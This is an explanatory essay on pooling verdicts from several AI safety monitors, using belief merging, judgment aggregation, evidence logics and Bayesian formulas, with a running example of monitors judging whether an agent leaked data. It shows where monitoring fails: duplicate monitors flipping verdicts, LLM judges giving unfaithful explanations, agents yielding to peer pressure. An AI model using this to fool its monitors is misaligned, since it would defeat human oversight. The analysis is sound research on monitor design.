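The ranking may contain ties, but it has to compare every pair of worlds. (Mathematicians call this a total pre-order.) A suitable assignment, which Konieczny and Pino Pérez call syncretic, meets six conditions:

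1. Worlds in which all the reports are true tie with one another.
2. They rank above every other world.
3. Equivalent profiles have the same ranking.
4. When two reports merge, each world in one of them has a counterpart in the other that ranks at least as high.
5. If two groups both rank ω at least as high as ω′, so does the joint group.
6. If, in addition, one of the groups ranks ω strictly higher, so does the joint group.

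The last two are close to the Pareto conditions of voting theory, under which a group should prefer an option that is better for some members and worse for none.

*On Egalitarian Belief Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2014) describes how to recover the ranking from the operator's results. The method compares two worlds by applying the operator with a constraint that permits only those two. If the result contains only one of them, that one ranks higher, and if it contains both, they tie. IC7 and IC8 ensure that these comparisons form a single ranking.

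The theorem lets designers define a ranking and check six conditions on it instead of testing an operator against every possible constraint. The ranking depends only on the reports, so μ just determines how far down the ranking the operator has to go. For A, B and C, the top-ranked combination is (1,0,0), where data left without authorisation and no harmful leak occurred. All three reports are true there, but μ forbids it, so the operator moves on to the next-best combinations. If the company later decided that some unauthorised transfers are harmless and relaxed μ to allow (1,0,0), the operator could use the same ranking without the monitors running again, and the group would believe that there was no harmful leak.

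### Measuring closeness

Most IC operators in use rank worlds by their distance from the reports. The designer chooses how to measure the distance between two worlds and how to combine a world's distances to the reports.

The Hamming distance is the number of facts on which two worlds differ. The drastic distance is 0 if the worlds are the same and 1 if they differ at all. Either one gives a distance from a world ω to a report K, which is the distance from ω to the nearest world in K:

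d(ω, K) = min { d(ω, ω′) : ω′ is in K }.

The sum combines a world's distances by adding them. Leximax sorts them from largest to smallest and compares the lists for different worlds in dictionary order, so the world with the smaller maximum distance ranks first and later entries only break ties.

The table applies Hamming distance to the three monitors.

| World | To A (e) | To B (¬a) | To C (¬h) | Sum | Sorted for leximax |
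|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1: data left without authorisation, a leak | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| w2: data left, with authorisation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| w3: no data left, no authorisation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| w4: authorised, but no data left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 |

The distance from w1 to C's report is 1 because changing h alone gives (1,0,0), where ¬h is true. That combination breaks μ, but C's report by itself does not exclude it. (Applying μ to each report before measuring would change the distances.) The smallest sum is 1, so the result is {w1, w2, w3}, or in symbols

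Δμ({A, B, C}) ≡ μ ∧ (e ∨ ¬a).

The alarm stays undecided because h is true in w1 and false in w2 and w3. Leximax gives the same result. The drastic distance does too, because each monitor reports on only one fact and so can be wrong about at most one. All four operators agree with cautious distributed belief here.

The methods give different results when a report contains several statements and only one is in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four experts on four vaccines. Two say that vaccines 1 and 2 work. The third says that vaccine 4 works but vaccine 1 does not. The fourth says that vaccine 1 works, and that vaccine 3 works if vaccine 2 does. The experts disagree only about vaccine 1, but each of the four methods gives a different answer.

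| Method | Vaccines the group believes to work |
|---|---|
| Merging with Hamming distance and sum | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| Merging with drastic distance and sum | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Combination (largest consistent sets of statements) | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Cautious distributed belief | none |

Combination leaves vaccine 1 undecided because it does not count how many experts support a statement. Drastic distance counts them, but it rejects the dissenting expert's whole report, including the undisputed claim about vaccine 4. Cautious belief requires the dissenter and the other three to agree, and they have no vaccine in common. With Hamming distance, the group overrules the dissenter on vaccine 1 but still accepts the claim about vaccine 4.

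This is an advantage when the dissenter's mistake was isolated, because the rest of its report is still good evidence. But if the monitor made the mistake because it read the log of a different session, the rest of its report is probably worthless, and drastic distance is the more sensible choice.

The choice of distance does not affect which postulates hold. Konieczny and Pino Pérez prove that any distance, with any reasonable way of combining distances, satisfies IC0, IC1, IC2, IC7 and IC8. The other four hold if the order of the reports makes no difference, and if adding the same further distance to two lists never changes which list is better. The sum and leximax meet both requirements, but taking the largest distance does not. In the example, the largest distance is 1 for all four worlds, so w4 would return to the result. This would break condition 6, because w2 is as close as w4 to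 the reports of B and C, and closer to A's.

### Majority and arbitration

The postulates allow operators with quite different attitudes to a minority. Konieczny and Pino Pérez single out two classes, each with one additional postulate. A majority operator satisfies

(Maj) for some number n, Δμ(E1 ⊔ E2ⁿ) ⊨ Δμ(E2),

where E2ⁿ is the profile E2 repeated n times. In other words, any group prevails if enough copies of it join. The postulate does not fix the number, so it is weaker than ordinary majority rule. The sum gives a majority operator with any distance.

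An arbitration operator looks for a result that no member finds very far from its own report. Its postulate is hard to read:

(Arb) If Δμ1(K1) ≡ Δμ2(K2), Δμ1↔¬μ2({K1, K2}) ≡ (μ1 ↔ ¬μ2), μ1 ⊭ μ2 and μ2 ⊭ μ1, then Δμ1∨μ2({K1, K2}) ≡ Δμ1(K1).

The arbitration condition is simpler to state in terms of rankings. Suppose K1 ranks ω above ω′, K2 ranks ω above ω″, and the two reports together rank ω′ and ω″ equal. Then the two together must rank ω above both, so the group prefers the middle option to either extreme. Leximax gives an arbitration operator whatever distance is used.

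Suppose two monitors each give a complete account, one reporting w1 and the other w4, which differ on all three facts. Under the sum of Hamming distances, every permitted world totals 3, so merging rules out none of them. Leximax compares each world's distances from largest to smallest. These are 3 and 0 for w1 and w4, and 2 and 1 for w2 and w3, so leximax selects the compromises w2 and w3.

The standard example, from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, concerns four co-owners of a block of flats. They can build any combination of a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park, but the rent will rise if they build two or more. Owners 1 and 2 want all three and do not mind whether the rent rises. Owner 3 wants nothing built and no rent rise. Owner 4 wants the tennis court and the car park without a rent rise, and has no view on the pool. The table gives Hamming distances for five of the twelve outcomes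 that the rent rule permits. None of the other seven is best on either measure.

| Outcome | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Sum | Sorted for leximax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, no rise | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3, 3, 2, 0 |
| Tennis court only, no rise | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Car park only, no rise | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Tennis court and car park, rise | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
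| All three, rise | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4, 1, 0, 0 |

The sum gives the outcome where everything is built and the rent rises, which fully satisfies owners 1 and 2 but is as far as possible from what owner 3 wants. Leximax gives either the tennis court or the car park, with no rent rise. No owner asked for either of these outcomes, but both are within two steps of what each owner wants.

Designers can also choose an operator in between. Konieczny and Pino Pérez mention raising each distance to a power before adding, which gives large disagreements more weight. Squaring the distances changes the co-owners' result, because a single facility then scores 10 and beats building everything, which scores 17. The operator still satisfies Maj, because enough additional owners who wanted everything would prevail.

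Everaere and colleagues relate majority operators to utilitarianism, which maximises total satisfaction, and arbitration operators to egalitarianism, which favours whoever is worst off. They also distinguish a synthesis view of merging, in which the result should represent the group's opinions as well as possible, whatever the facts are, from an epistemic view, in which it should find the true state of the world. They consider majority operators the natural choice for the epistemic view, but their argument depends on treating each report as a noisy signal of the facts.

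AI monitors belong on the epistemic side because they have no stake in the result, whereas a co-owner has to live with the decision and can reasonably object to being ignored. Arbitration can also miss a leak that most monitors report. If a second monitor reporting w1 joins the earlier pair, two monitors report a harmful leak and one reports w4. The sum now selects w1, with a total of 3 against 5, 5 and 6 for w2, w3 and w4. Leximax still selects w2 and w3, neither of which includes a leak. Even ninety-nine monitors reporting w1 would not change this, because w1 is three steps from the w4 report, while w2 is at most two steps from any report.

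Leximax also contradicts something every monitor agrees on here. All three reports imply that exactly one of e and a is true, since in w1 data left without authorisation, and in w4 a transfer was authorised but no data left. In w2 both are true, and in w3 neither is. Konieczny and Pino Pérez discuss a disjunction property that prevents this by requiring the result to stay within the worlds that at least one report leaves open, provided that some of those worlds satisfy μ. They compare this to doctors who propose different treatments for a patient, where choosing one treatment is safer than blending them. An operator based on leximin, which sorts the distances from smallest to largest, has this property and still satisfies all nine postulates. It would choose w1 here.

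With drastic distance, the choice between majority and arbitration makes no difference. Haret, Pfandler and Woltran note in *Beyond IC Postulates* that sum, leximax and leximin then always give the same result. Every distance is 0 or 1, so all three choose the worlds that fit the largest number of reports.

### Why not vote on each statement?

A simpler procedure would take a vote on e, another on a and another on h. Applied to the original reports, with silence counted as abstention, it gives e, ¬a and ¬h by one vote to nil each, and this result breaks μ. Abstentions are not the cause. Suppose each monitor extends its report to a complete account that satisfies μ:

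| Monitor | Account | Did data leave? (e) | Was it authorised? (a) | Was there a leak? (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | w1 | yes | no | yes |
| B | w3 | no | no | no |
| C | w2 | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | none | yes | no | no |

The majority's account is inconsistent with μ, even though each monitor's account is consistent with it. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it using a court of three judges who decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade an action and the defendant performed it. Most of the judges can affirm each condition even though most deny liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Poisson had noticed a similar problem in 1837. The philosopher Philip Pettit later called the paradox the discursive dilemma, since it can affect any group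 that must take a position on several connected statements.

One response is to vote only on the premises, e and a, and deduce h, which in the table gives a leak. Another is to vote only on h, which gives no leak. Pigozzi and Hartmann object to both in *Merging judgments and the problem of truth-tracking*. For some rules it is unclear which statements are the premises, and different choices lead to different verdicts. Voting on the conclusion alone gives a verdict with no reasons, so a reviewer checking it would not know whether to start with the network log or the permission table.

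No cleverer way of counting votes on single statements would help. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that, for sets of connected statements like these, only a dictatorship meets four conditions together:

- It accepts every combination of complete and consistent individual accounts.
- It returns a complete and consistent account.
- It decides each statement solely from the votes on that statement (independence).
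- It preserves unanimous judgements.

In a dictatorship, the result always copies the same member.

Merging gives up independence. In *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017) argue that independence was never a sensible requirement. In their example, six people judge five facts, and four of the six accept the first one. In one scenario, everyone agrees that the five facts cannot all be true, and five of the six accept each of the others. At least one fact must be rejected, and the first has the least support. In another scenario, the same four people accept all five facts and the other two reject them all. The majority view is then consistent, so there is no reason to reject the first fact. The best answer on the first fact therefore differs between the scenarios, even though the votes on it are the same.

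The result of voting on single statements also depends on which statements are put to the vote. Everaere and colleagues describe four agents and two yes-or-no facts, where each agent is certain of a different one of the four possible combinations. If the agents vote on only three of the combinations, a majority rejects each, which implies the fourth, even though three of the four agents reject that one too. If they vote on all four, a majority rejects every one, although one must be true. Merging by the sum of Hamming distances leaves both facts open, because all four combinations have the same total distance from the agents' beliefs.

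Pigozzi (2006), in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma*, applied merging operators to this problem. In the later paper with Hartmann, seven judges decide a contract case. Three accept both conditions and find the defendant liable, two accept only the first condition, and two accept only the second. Voting on each statement separately gives majorities of five to two for each condition but four to three against liability. The Hamming distances from the judges' views add up to 8 for "both conditions, liable", 10 for each account with a single condition, and 13 for neither. Merging selects the account with the smallest sum, so the defendant is found liable, contrary to the direct vote, on the grounds that both conditions are met.

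For the full accounts of A, B and C, the sums for w1 to w4 are 4, 4, 4 and 5, so the result is again e ∨ ¬a, which leaves the alarm undecided. Unlike a vote, merging may leave a question open when the reports do not settle it.

Hamming distance has a similar weakness, because it depends on which facts have names. Worlds w1 and w2 differ on a and h, but h changes only because a does, so a single disagreement counts twice. If the company described worlds by e and a alone and worked out h afterwards, the sums would be 2, 3, 3 and 4. The result would then be w1, and the operator would raise the alarm. IC3 doesn't prevent this, because it covers different wordings in one vocabulary, and here the vocabulary changes. Haret and colleagues study a related case, in which two variables turn out to stand for the same fact. Adding their equivalence to μ can give a different result from replacing one variable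 with the other. So a company that uses Hamming distance has to decide in advance which facts are basic, and that decision can determine whether it gets an alarm.

### Merging inside epistemic logic

Konieczny and Pino Pérez treat merging as a function applied to reports from outside their language, so the reports cannot refer to it. Liau adds merging to the language of multi-agent epistemic logic, alongside distributed belief, so it can appear in any statement.

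The basic version of the logic covers sources with a known order of reliability. If O is an order such as A > B > C, then [O]φ means that φ holds after merging in that order. Liau defines two merging strategies. Level skipping, the method already applied to the six rankings of A, B and C, leaves out only the sources that conflict with those accepted before them. Level cutting stops at the first conflict and drops that source and every less reliable one. In one of Liau's examples, four databases contain, in order of reliability, p, q, ¬p ∨ ¬q, and r ∧ s. Skipping omits only the third database and gives p, q, r and s, while cutting also omits the fourth and gives only p and q, even though nothing contradicts r or s.

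Under both strategies, the merged belief is the distributed belief of the sources that remain. Liau gives axioms for each strategy and proves that they yield all the valid statements and no others.

An extended version adds the IC operators. The statement [Δφ(G)]ψ means that ψ holds after the group G merges its beliefs under the constraint φ. Liau gives every profile of belief states a ranking of the worlds, subject to the conditions of the representation theorem, and the statement is true if ψ holds in the best-ranked worlds where φ is true. (A slightly longer definition covers infinite models, which may have no best world.)

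In the example, with Hamming distance and the sum, [Δμ(G)](e ∨ ¬a) is true, while [Δμ(G)]h and [Δμ(G)]¬h are both false. On the same reports, distributed belief becomes inconsistent if the model contains only the worlds that μ permits. If the model contains all eight combinations, distributed belief leaves only (1,0,0), which μ forbids.

An auditor can also use Liau's language to reason about merging itself. Suppose the auditor knows only that the pooled result is p when source 1 has priority and ¬p when source 2 has priority. If the two sources were consistent with each other, both results would equal their distributed belief, which would then contain both p and ¬p. So the sources must conflict, and each pooled result is the belief of the source with priority. The auditor can conclude that source 1 believes p and source 2 believes ¬p without seeing either report.

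Sources can also have false beliefs about merging. In another of Liau's examples, agent 1 believes that its beliefs are consistent with agent 2's, so it expects the merged result to include both. Their beliefs actually conflict, and the result contains only those of whichever agent has priority. A constraint can also be about beliefs, for instance that monitor B does not know about today's permission changes, whereas the constraints of Konieczny and Pino Pérez can only be about the facts.

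Liau includes a majority merging operator that multiplies each agent's distance by a weight before adding the results. Giving A a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1 raises the total for w3 to 2 and leaves w1 and w2 at 1. The group then believes that data left the company, the same conclusion that follows when A is known to be the most reliable monitor.

The extended logic is less complete than the basic one. Two of its worlds can agree on every fact and differ only in what the agents believe there, so counting the facts on which they differ no longer measures the distance between them. Liau simply assumes that some distance exists. The arbitration operator takes only two agents at a time, and the order in which a team pairs its monitors can affect the result. Liau also leaves open the search for axioms that capture every valid statement about majority, arbitration and IC merging.

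## Pooling the evidence instead of the verdicts

Distributed belief and belief merging both start from conclusions the members have already reached. On a rival view, a group should first combine what its members observed and only then form a belief. The company would combine whatever C found in the session with the network log and the permission table, then draw one conclusion from all of it, instead of pooling C's conclusion that there was no harmful leak.

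The two procedures can give different answers because a monitor's conclusion does not include its reasons. Two monitors may agree for reasons that contradict each other, or one may repeat a default assumption that another has checked.

### Pieces of evidence that conflict

Standard models of belief record which worlds an agent considers possible, but not why it excluded the others. *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief* (van Benthem and Pacuit, 2011) introduced evidence models, which also record the reasons. An agent has a collection of pieces of evidence, each represented by the set of worlds that fit it. A piece may be false, meaning it leaves out the actual world, and the agent may be unable to tell which pieces are false. Two pieces may have no world in common. The models require only that no single piece be contradictory and that the set of all worlds, which is uninformative, count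 as a piece.

An agent has evidence for φ if at least one piece of evidence implies φ. It can therefore have evidence for both φ and ¬φ, or evidence for each of two statements but not for their conjunction. Belief depends on all the evidence. The agent believes φ if every maximally consistent collection of pieces implies φ.

If the reports of A, B and C each count as one piece, this gives the same result as cautious distributed belief, e ∨ ¬a. The two methods differ when a monitor supplies several pieces. Suppose C also found that the agent had deleted its local copy of the file. If this finding is part of a single report, it is kept or dropped together with ¬h, and the group does not believe it because A and B do not support it. If it is a separate piece, it conflicts with nothing and belongs to every maximal collection, so the group believes it.

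This resembles combination, the older method that IC3 excludes because its result depends on whether a source lists p and q separately or writes p ∧ q. That difference is meaningful in an evidence model, because one of two separate observations can fail without the other, while a single observation of p ∧ q fails as a whole. But a program that split every sentence at "and" would make it look as if the monitor had made more observations than it had.

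The evidence also ranks the worlds. In *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures*, van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit (2013) treat one world as at least as plausible as another if it fits every piece of evidence that the other fits. In the example, w2 and w3 are more plausible than w4, which fits only C's evidence. But w1 and w4 are not comparable, because w1 fits A's and B's evidence but not C's. An IC merging operator has to compare every pair of worlds, and the one that sums Hamming distances ranks w1 above w4 by counting monitors, which the evidence ranking never does.

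For groups, van Benthem and Pacuit sketch three possible notions of shared evidence. Applied to A and B, they give different answers about the leak:

- Putting all the pieces into one collection gives the group evidence for e and evidence for ¬a, but no piece that implies h.
- Keeping only the pieces that both members have leaves nothing informative.
- Intersecting each piece of A's with each piece of B's, and keeping the results that are not empty, produces {w1}, which is evidence for h.

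The group would believe h under the first option too, since belief already combines consistent pieces of evidence. Van Benthem and Pacuit left open how these notions relate to distributed belief.

### Arguments and justifications

A later version of the theory uses topology, which studies families of "open" sets. Such a family contains every union of its members and every intersection of finitely many of them. *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence* (Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2022) interprets these operations as ways to combine evidence. Intersecting pieces of evidence that are consistent with each other gives combined evidence. A union of combined evidence is an argument, which may support the same conclusion in several ways. An argument is a justification if no other available evidence contradicts it, and an agent believes φ if it has a justification that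 implies φ.

In the example, combining the evidence from each pair of monitors gives {w1}, {w2} and {w3}. A justification must overlap with all three, so the strongest one is {w1, w2, w3}, and the belief is again e ∨ ¬a. A's report, {w1, w2}, is an argument for e but not a justification, because it doesn't overlap with {w3}, which comes from combining B's and C's evidence.

The topological definition agrees with the earlier one when there are finitely many pieces of evidence, but with infinitely many, the earlier one can produce contradictions. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (Shi, Smets and Velázquez-Quesada, 2017) gives an example in which, for every natural number n, there is a piece of evidence that an unknown number is at least n. Any finite selection of these pieces is consistent, so together they form a single maximal collection, but no number satisfies them all.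 The agent therefore believes a contradiction under the earlier definition, which the topological definition avoids. Monitoring logs are finite, so a company could use either definition.

Shi and colleagues also allow conflicting evidence to have unequal force. In their models, one argument may attack another that does not attack it back, and belief rests on the arguments that can be defended against every attack. If the company decides that the network log defeats the combined evidence of B and C, but not the reverse, then nothing attacks A's argument, and the group believes that data left the company.

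The drawback, as with bold belief, is that an agent may believe two statements without believing their conjunction. In an example from the same paper, Tom asks colleagues what new animal the zoo has bought. Some say a penguin, some a pterosaur and some a bat. Two colleagues he trusts more say that it can fly and that it is not a mammal. Tom believes each of these statements but not their conjunction, which would commit him to the pterosaur.

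### A group can believe less than its members

*Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* (Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes, 2025) extends the topological theory to groups. It separates hard evidence, which is always true, from soft evidence, which may be false. A group's evidence consists of all its members' evidence and every consistent combination of it. Like an individual, the group believes whatever follows from a justification that none of its evidence contradicts.

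Group belief in this sense need not include something that every member believes. Baltag and colleagues illustrate this with a murder trial. Charles is guilty if he killed his wife or intended to, since either is a crime in the story. Alice, the jury foreperson, has heard only the evidence given in court, and Detective Bob has only evidence that the court excluded.

| | Did Charles kill her? | Did he intend to? | Belief |
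|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | No: a friend gives him an alibi (false) | Yes: he asked about life insurance payouts days before (true) | Guilty |
| Bob | Yes: a drunk witness identified him (true) | No: he produced years of love letters (forged) | Guilty |
| Both together | Evidence on both sides | Evidence on both sides | Undecided |

Alice's evidence is consistent, and so is Bob's. Once they pool it, the false alibi and the forged letters together imply that Charles is innocent, and no justification for his guilt remains. If Alice and Bob had pooled only the verdict "guilty", cautious distributed belief and every IC merging operator would have returned it unchanged.

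The same thing can happen when two monitors both raise an alarm about a leak. One has evidence that data left by upload and not by email, and the other has evidence of the reverse. Each monitor's evidence contradicts the other's reason for the alarm, so there may have been no leak at all. Someone who sees only the two alarms will miss this and think that the second confirms the first.

Other logicians had treated this loss of members' beliefs as an objection to the topological definition. They proposed alternatives that restore group monotonicity, so that a group knows whatever any of its members knows. One alternative pools only the evidence that counts as a justification for the member who has it. Baltag and colleagues reply that the loss is "a feature, not a bug". Members cannot tell knowledge based on fallible evidence from a mistaken belief, so they cannot share only what they know.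 They can share all their evidence, and Baltag and colleagues prove that each member's beliefs would then match the group's. A member may lose a belief in the process because the others' evidence can overturn it.

The reply applies well to AI monitors, which have no way to label their correct outputs. But Charles is in fact guilty in the story, so Alice and Bob lose a true belief by sharing their evidence. A company that cancelled alarms whenever the pooled evidence was inconclusive would likewise cancel some correct ones.

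The group's evidence never shrinks when members join, but its beliefs can. If a member knows φ and the group believes φ, the group also knows φ. The group may suspend judgement on something a member knows, but it never believes the negation. Suppose w1 is the actual world. A then knows that data left the company, because its evidence for this is true and none of its other evidence contradicts it. After pooling, the group suspends judgement on whether data left.

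### Adding up degrees of belief

Unlike any of these models, the graded distributed belief of Lorini and Rozplokhas records how strong a piece of evidence is. It builds on belief-base semantics, in which each agent stores a list of statements and considers a world possible if every statement on its list is true there. In the graded version, each statement has a whole-number degree, and a group adds up its members' degrees.

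A world's implausibility is the sum of the degrees of the group's statements that are false in it. The group believes φ with strength at least k if φ is true in every world whose implausibility is at most k. Equivalently, φ still follows from the group's statements after we remove any set of them whose degrees add up to at most k.

Suppose A reports e with degree 3, B reports ¬a with degree 2, C reports ¬h with degree 1, and μ is beyond dispute.

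| World | Reports that are false there | Implausibility | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | C | 1 | yes |
| w2 | B | 2 | no |
| w3 | A | 3 | no |
| w4 | A and B | 3 + 2 = 5 | no |

No world has implausibility 0, because the three reports are inconsistent. Lorini and Rozplokhas define a group's disagreement as the smallest total degree of the information that must be removed to make the rest consistent. Here the disagreement is 1, because removing C's report, which has degree 1, makes the other two consistent.

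Removing statements worth 1 leaves only w1, so the group believes h. With a budget of 2, one could instead remove B's report, which leaves w2, where there was no leak. The strength of h is therefore 1. By the same method, the strength of e is 2 and that of e ∨ ¬a is 4. The strength of ¬h is 0, which is uninformative because every statement has a strength of at least 0 in an inconsistent group. A belief has content only if its strength is at least as great as the disagreement. The strength of h equals the disagreement, so the group just barely believes that there was a leak.

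Strength on its own can mislead. A and B without C also believe h with strength 1, so adding C's contrary report leaves the strength unchanged and raises the disagreement from 0 to 1. A dashboard that showed only the strength of each alarm would hide that a monitor had contradicted it.

Separate disputes add to a group's total disagreement. In Lorini and Rozplokhas's example of a funding committee, Cath denies what Ann believes and John denies what Bob believes. Each dispute requires someone to give way, so the committee's disagreement is at least the smaller of Ann's and Cath's degrees of belief plus the smaller of Bob's and John's.

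Lorini and Rozplokhas state that adding degrees assumes "agent independence and epistemic egalitarianism". Egalitarianism means that a degree of 2 counts the same whoever holds it. The independence assumption matters more here. Suppose the company runs two more copies of C, which read the same session and also report ¬h with degree 1. The implausibility of w1 rises to 3 while that of w2 stays at 2, so the group now believes that the transfer was authorised and there was no leak, even though the copies examined nothing new. A monitor can also double the weight of a finding by storing it as two differently worded statements.

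The logic also doesn't specify where the degrees come from. A company could base them on each monitor's record of misses and false alarms, but it would have to decide how much better a monitor must be to get a 3 instead of a 2. The verdict in the example depends on that decision, because w1 and w2 would tie if B's degree were 1 instead of 2.

### Does pooling find the truth?

A pooling method might satisfy every postulate and still settle on a false belief. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge* (Gierasimczuk and Skafte, 2026) therefore examines whether a group's merged belief eventually settles on the actual world. The agents start with the same ranking of worlds by plausibility, and each receives its own stream of observations. In the main part of the paper, every observation is true. Together, the agents see every observation that is true in the actual world, though no single agent has to see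 them all.

The simplest agents use conditioning: they discard every world that conflicts with an observation. To merge their views, the group intersects the sets of worlds that the agents have left. Gierasimczuk and Skafte prove that, at every stage, this leaves exactly the worlds that a single agent would have left if it had received all the observations. This holds because discarding worlds one observation at a time has the same effect as discarding them for all the observations at once, so neither the order of the observations nor their division among agents matters. The group can therefore learn the truth if and only if a single agent with all the data could.

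This is the strongest case for pooling by intersection, but it holds only if every observation is true, because agents that update by conditioning can never recover a world they have discarded.

Lexicographic revision is gentler because an agent keeps all its worlds. It ranks those that fit the new observation above those that do not and otherwise leaves the order as it was, so later evidence can reverse an error. The natural way to merge such agents is to intersect their rankings, so that the group ranks one world above another only if every agent does. Gierasimczuk and Skafte show that this can fail with two agents.

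There are two worlds, s and t, and s is the actual one. Observation p is true in both, and q only in s. Both agents begin by ranking t higher. Agent 1 observes p and q, and moves s to the top. Agent 2 observes only p, which gives it no reason to change. The agents now rank the worlds in opposite orders, so the intersection ranks neither above the other. The group stays undecided forever, although it has received all the evidence. A majority vote does worse if a third agent also sees only p, because two of the three then prefer t and the group is permanently wrong.

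For monitors, t might be the default assumption that a session is harmless, and q an entry in a network log that only one monitor reads. The other two report "harmless" because they have seen no evidence against it. Their rankings only repeat the default assumption, even though they look like opposing evidence.

To fix this, Gierasimczuk and Skafte propose a descendant merge, which compares each agent's ranking with the shared starting point and counts only the changes. Agent 1 has changed the order of s and t, while agent 2 has changed nothing, so the group ranks s first. They conjecture that, from a suitable starting ranking, this method always leads a group to the truth if the truth is learnable, and that its output is always a proper ranking. They have checked examples but proved neither claim.

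The descendant merge also handles errors poorly. Suppose t is the actual world. Agent 1 wrongly observes q and moves s to the top, and agent 2 later observes that q is false. Agent 2 already ranked t first, so the correction changes nothing in its ranking. The merge therefore reflects only the mistake, and the group settles on s. Gierasimczuk and Skafte can repair this case by giving priority to the agent with the later information, but someone has to know which agent that is, since listing the agents in the opposite order gives the wrong answer again. A shared log of timestamped observations would avoid the problem because the correction would have its own entry.

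### Monitors that return only a verdict

The main objection to pooling evidence is that many monitors don't provide any. The output of a probe or a classifier does not separate the evidence from the verdict.

One reply is to count the verdict as evidence. The 2022 paper by Baltag and colleagues allows this, since its definition of evidence includes testimony, default assumptions and even biases. C's verdict then becomes the piece of evidence {w2, w3, w4}, and the logic works as before. But if every monitor supplies only its verdict, pooling evidence amounts to pooling verdicts and loses its advantages. For instance, nobody could tell that two alarms rest on contradictory grounds.

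Language-model judges can give reasons, and asking for them seems to improve their verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares judges that explain their reasoning before giving a verdict with judges that give only a verdict. Consistency fell widely without the explanation, on both the easier and the harder test questions.

The reasons a monitor gives may still not be the ones behind its verdict. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), language-model judges can produce explanations that persuade people but cite features that played no part in the decision. The paper proposes testing for this by keeping the evidence fixed, changing an irrelevant cue and checking whether the verdict or the explanation changes. A company could run this test on C by changing only the name of the model whose session C reads. If C's reasons changed, treating them as observations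 would add invented evidence to the pool.

A stricter approach admits only evidence that a program can check. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) presents a protocol for groups of language-model agents, which sometimes change their answers under pressure from other agents without learning anything new. A contract fixed in advance lists which kinds of evidence permit which changes to a shared belief. The evidence must be a verifiable record, such as a tool's output or a passage from an approved source. A separate program holds the official belief and enforces the contract, so argument alone cannot change the favoured answer.

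In Alqithami's experiments, the protocol kept answers stable on 3,000 test items where agents exchanged messages without evidence. Its benefit was less clear when there was evidence. On 200 scientific claims, the protocol corrected 20 answers and made 12 worse, for an accuracy of 53.0%, against 49.0% for the baseline without the contract. The difference was not statistically conclusive, and a model simply given the retrieved passages reached 61.5%. Alqithami also notes that a signature proves where a record came from but not that its label is correct.

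Under such a contract, C could exclude w1 only by citing a record, such as an entry showing that the destination server was internal. Reporting ¬h would not be enough. If C had no such record, the group would conclude from the evidence of A and B that there was a leak. This is reasonable if C had no good basis for its report. But a probe can detect properties that appear nowhere in the text, and a rule that requires a checkable record would discard the probe's report even when it is right.

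The economist and philosopher Franz Dietrich offers a way to pool evidence without disclosing it. In *Bayesian Group Belief*, Dietrich (2008) assumes that each member starts with a probability for a hypothesis and updates it on private information. It is then enough to know each member's probability before and after. If all n members start from the same prior p, and their information is independent given the facts, the group's probability π for a hypothesis H is

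π(H) ∝ π₁(H) × … × πₙ(H) / p(H)ⁿ⁻¹,

where π₁ to πₙ are the members' updated probabilities and ∝ means that the results have to be scaled to add up to 1. Dividing by the prior prevents the group from counting its shared starting point n times.

Suppose two monitors each give a 70% probability that an action is dangerous. If both started at 50%, their evidence points toward danger, and the formula gives about 84%. If both started at 90%, their evidence points toward safety, and the formula gives about 38%. Averaging gives 70% in both cases because it ignores the starting probabilities.

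The formula needs probabilities, and a severity score from 1 to 10 is not a probability. It also needs independent observations, which the leak example does not have. Suppose that w1 to w4 are equally likely at first, so the probability of a leak is 1/4. A observes e, which raises it to 1/2, and B observes ¬a, which also raises it to 1/2. The formula then gives the group a probability of 3/4, but the correct probability is 1, because e and ¬a cannot both be true without a leak. The formula's answer is too low because the two observations are not independent given no leak.

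The loss comes from asking A and B only about the leak. If they gave probabilities for each of the four worlds, A would divide its probability between w1 and w2, and B between w1 and w3. Multiplying the two distributions would rule out every world except w1, so the group would be certain of the leak.

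## Treating reports as noisy signals of the facts

Dietrich's formula needs probabilities, but most monitors return only an alarm or a report. A company that knows how often each monitor errs can still treat the reports as noisy signals and infer which facts probably produced them. On this view, a pooling rule is good if it usually recovers the true state of the world, and judging whether it will requires knowing how the monitors err.

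### What one, two and three alarms are worth

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor raises an alarm on 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it flags 900 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 1.8% of its alarms are correct.

Bayes' rule extends this to several monitors with independent errors, which means that, given the facts, one monitor's mistake does not change the chance of another's. An alarm is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely on a dangerous action as on a harmless one, so each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 18. After n alarms,

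odds of danger = (1/999) × 18ⁿ.

| Monitors, all raising an alarm | Dangerous actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Two | 810 | 2,498 | 24% |
| Three | 729 | 125 | 85% |

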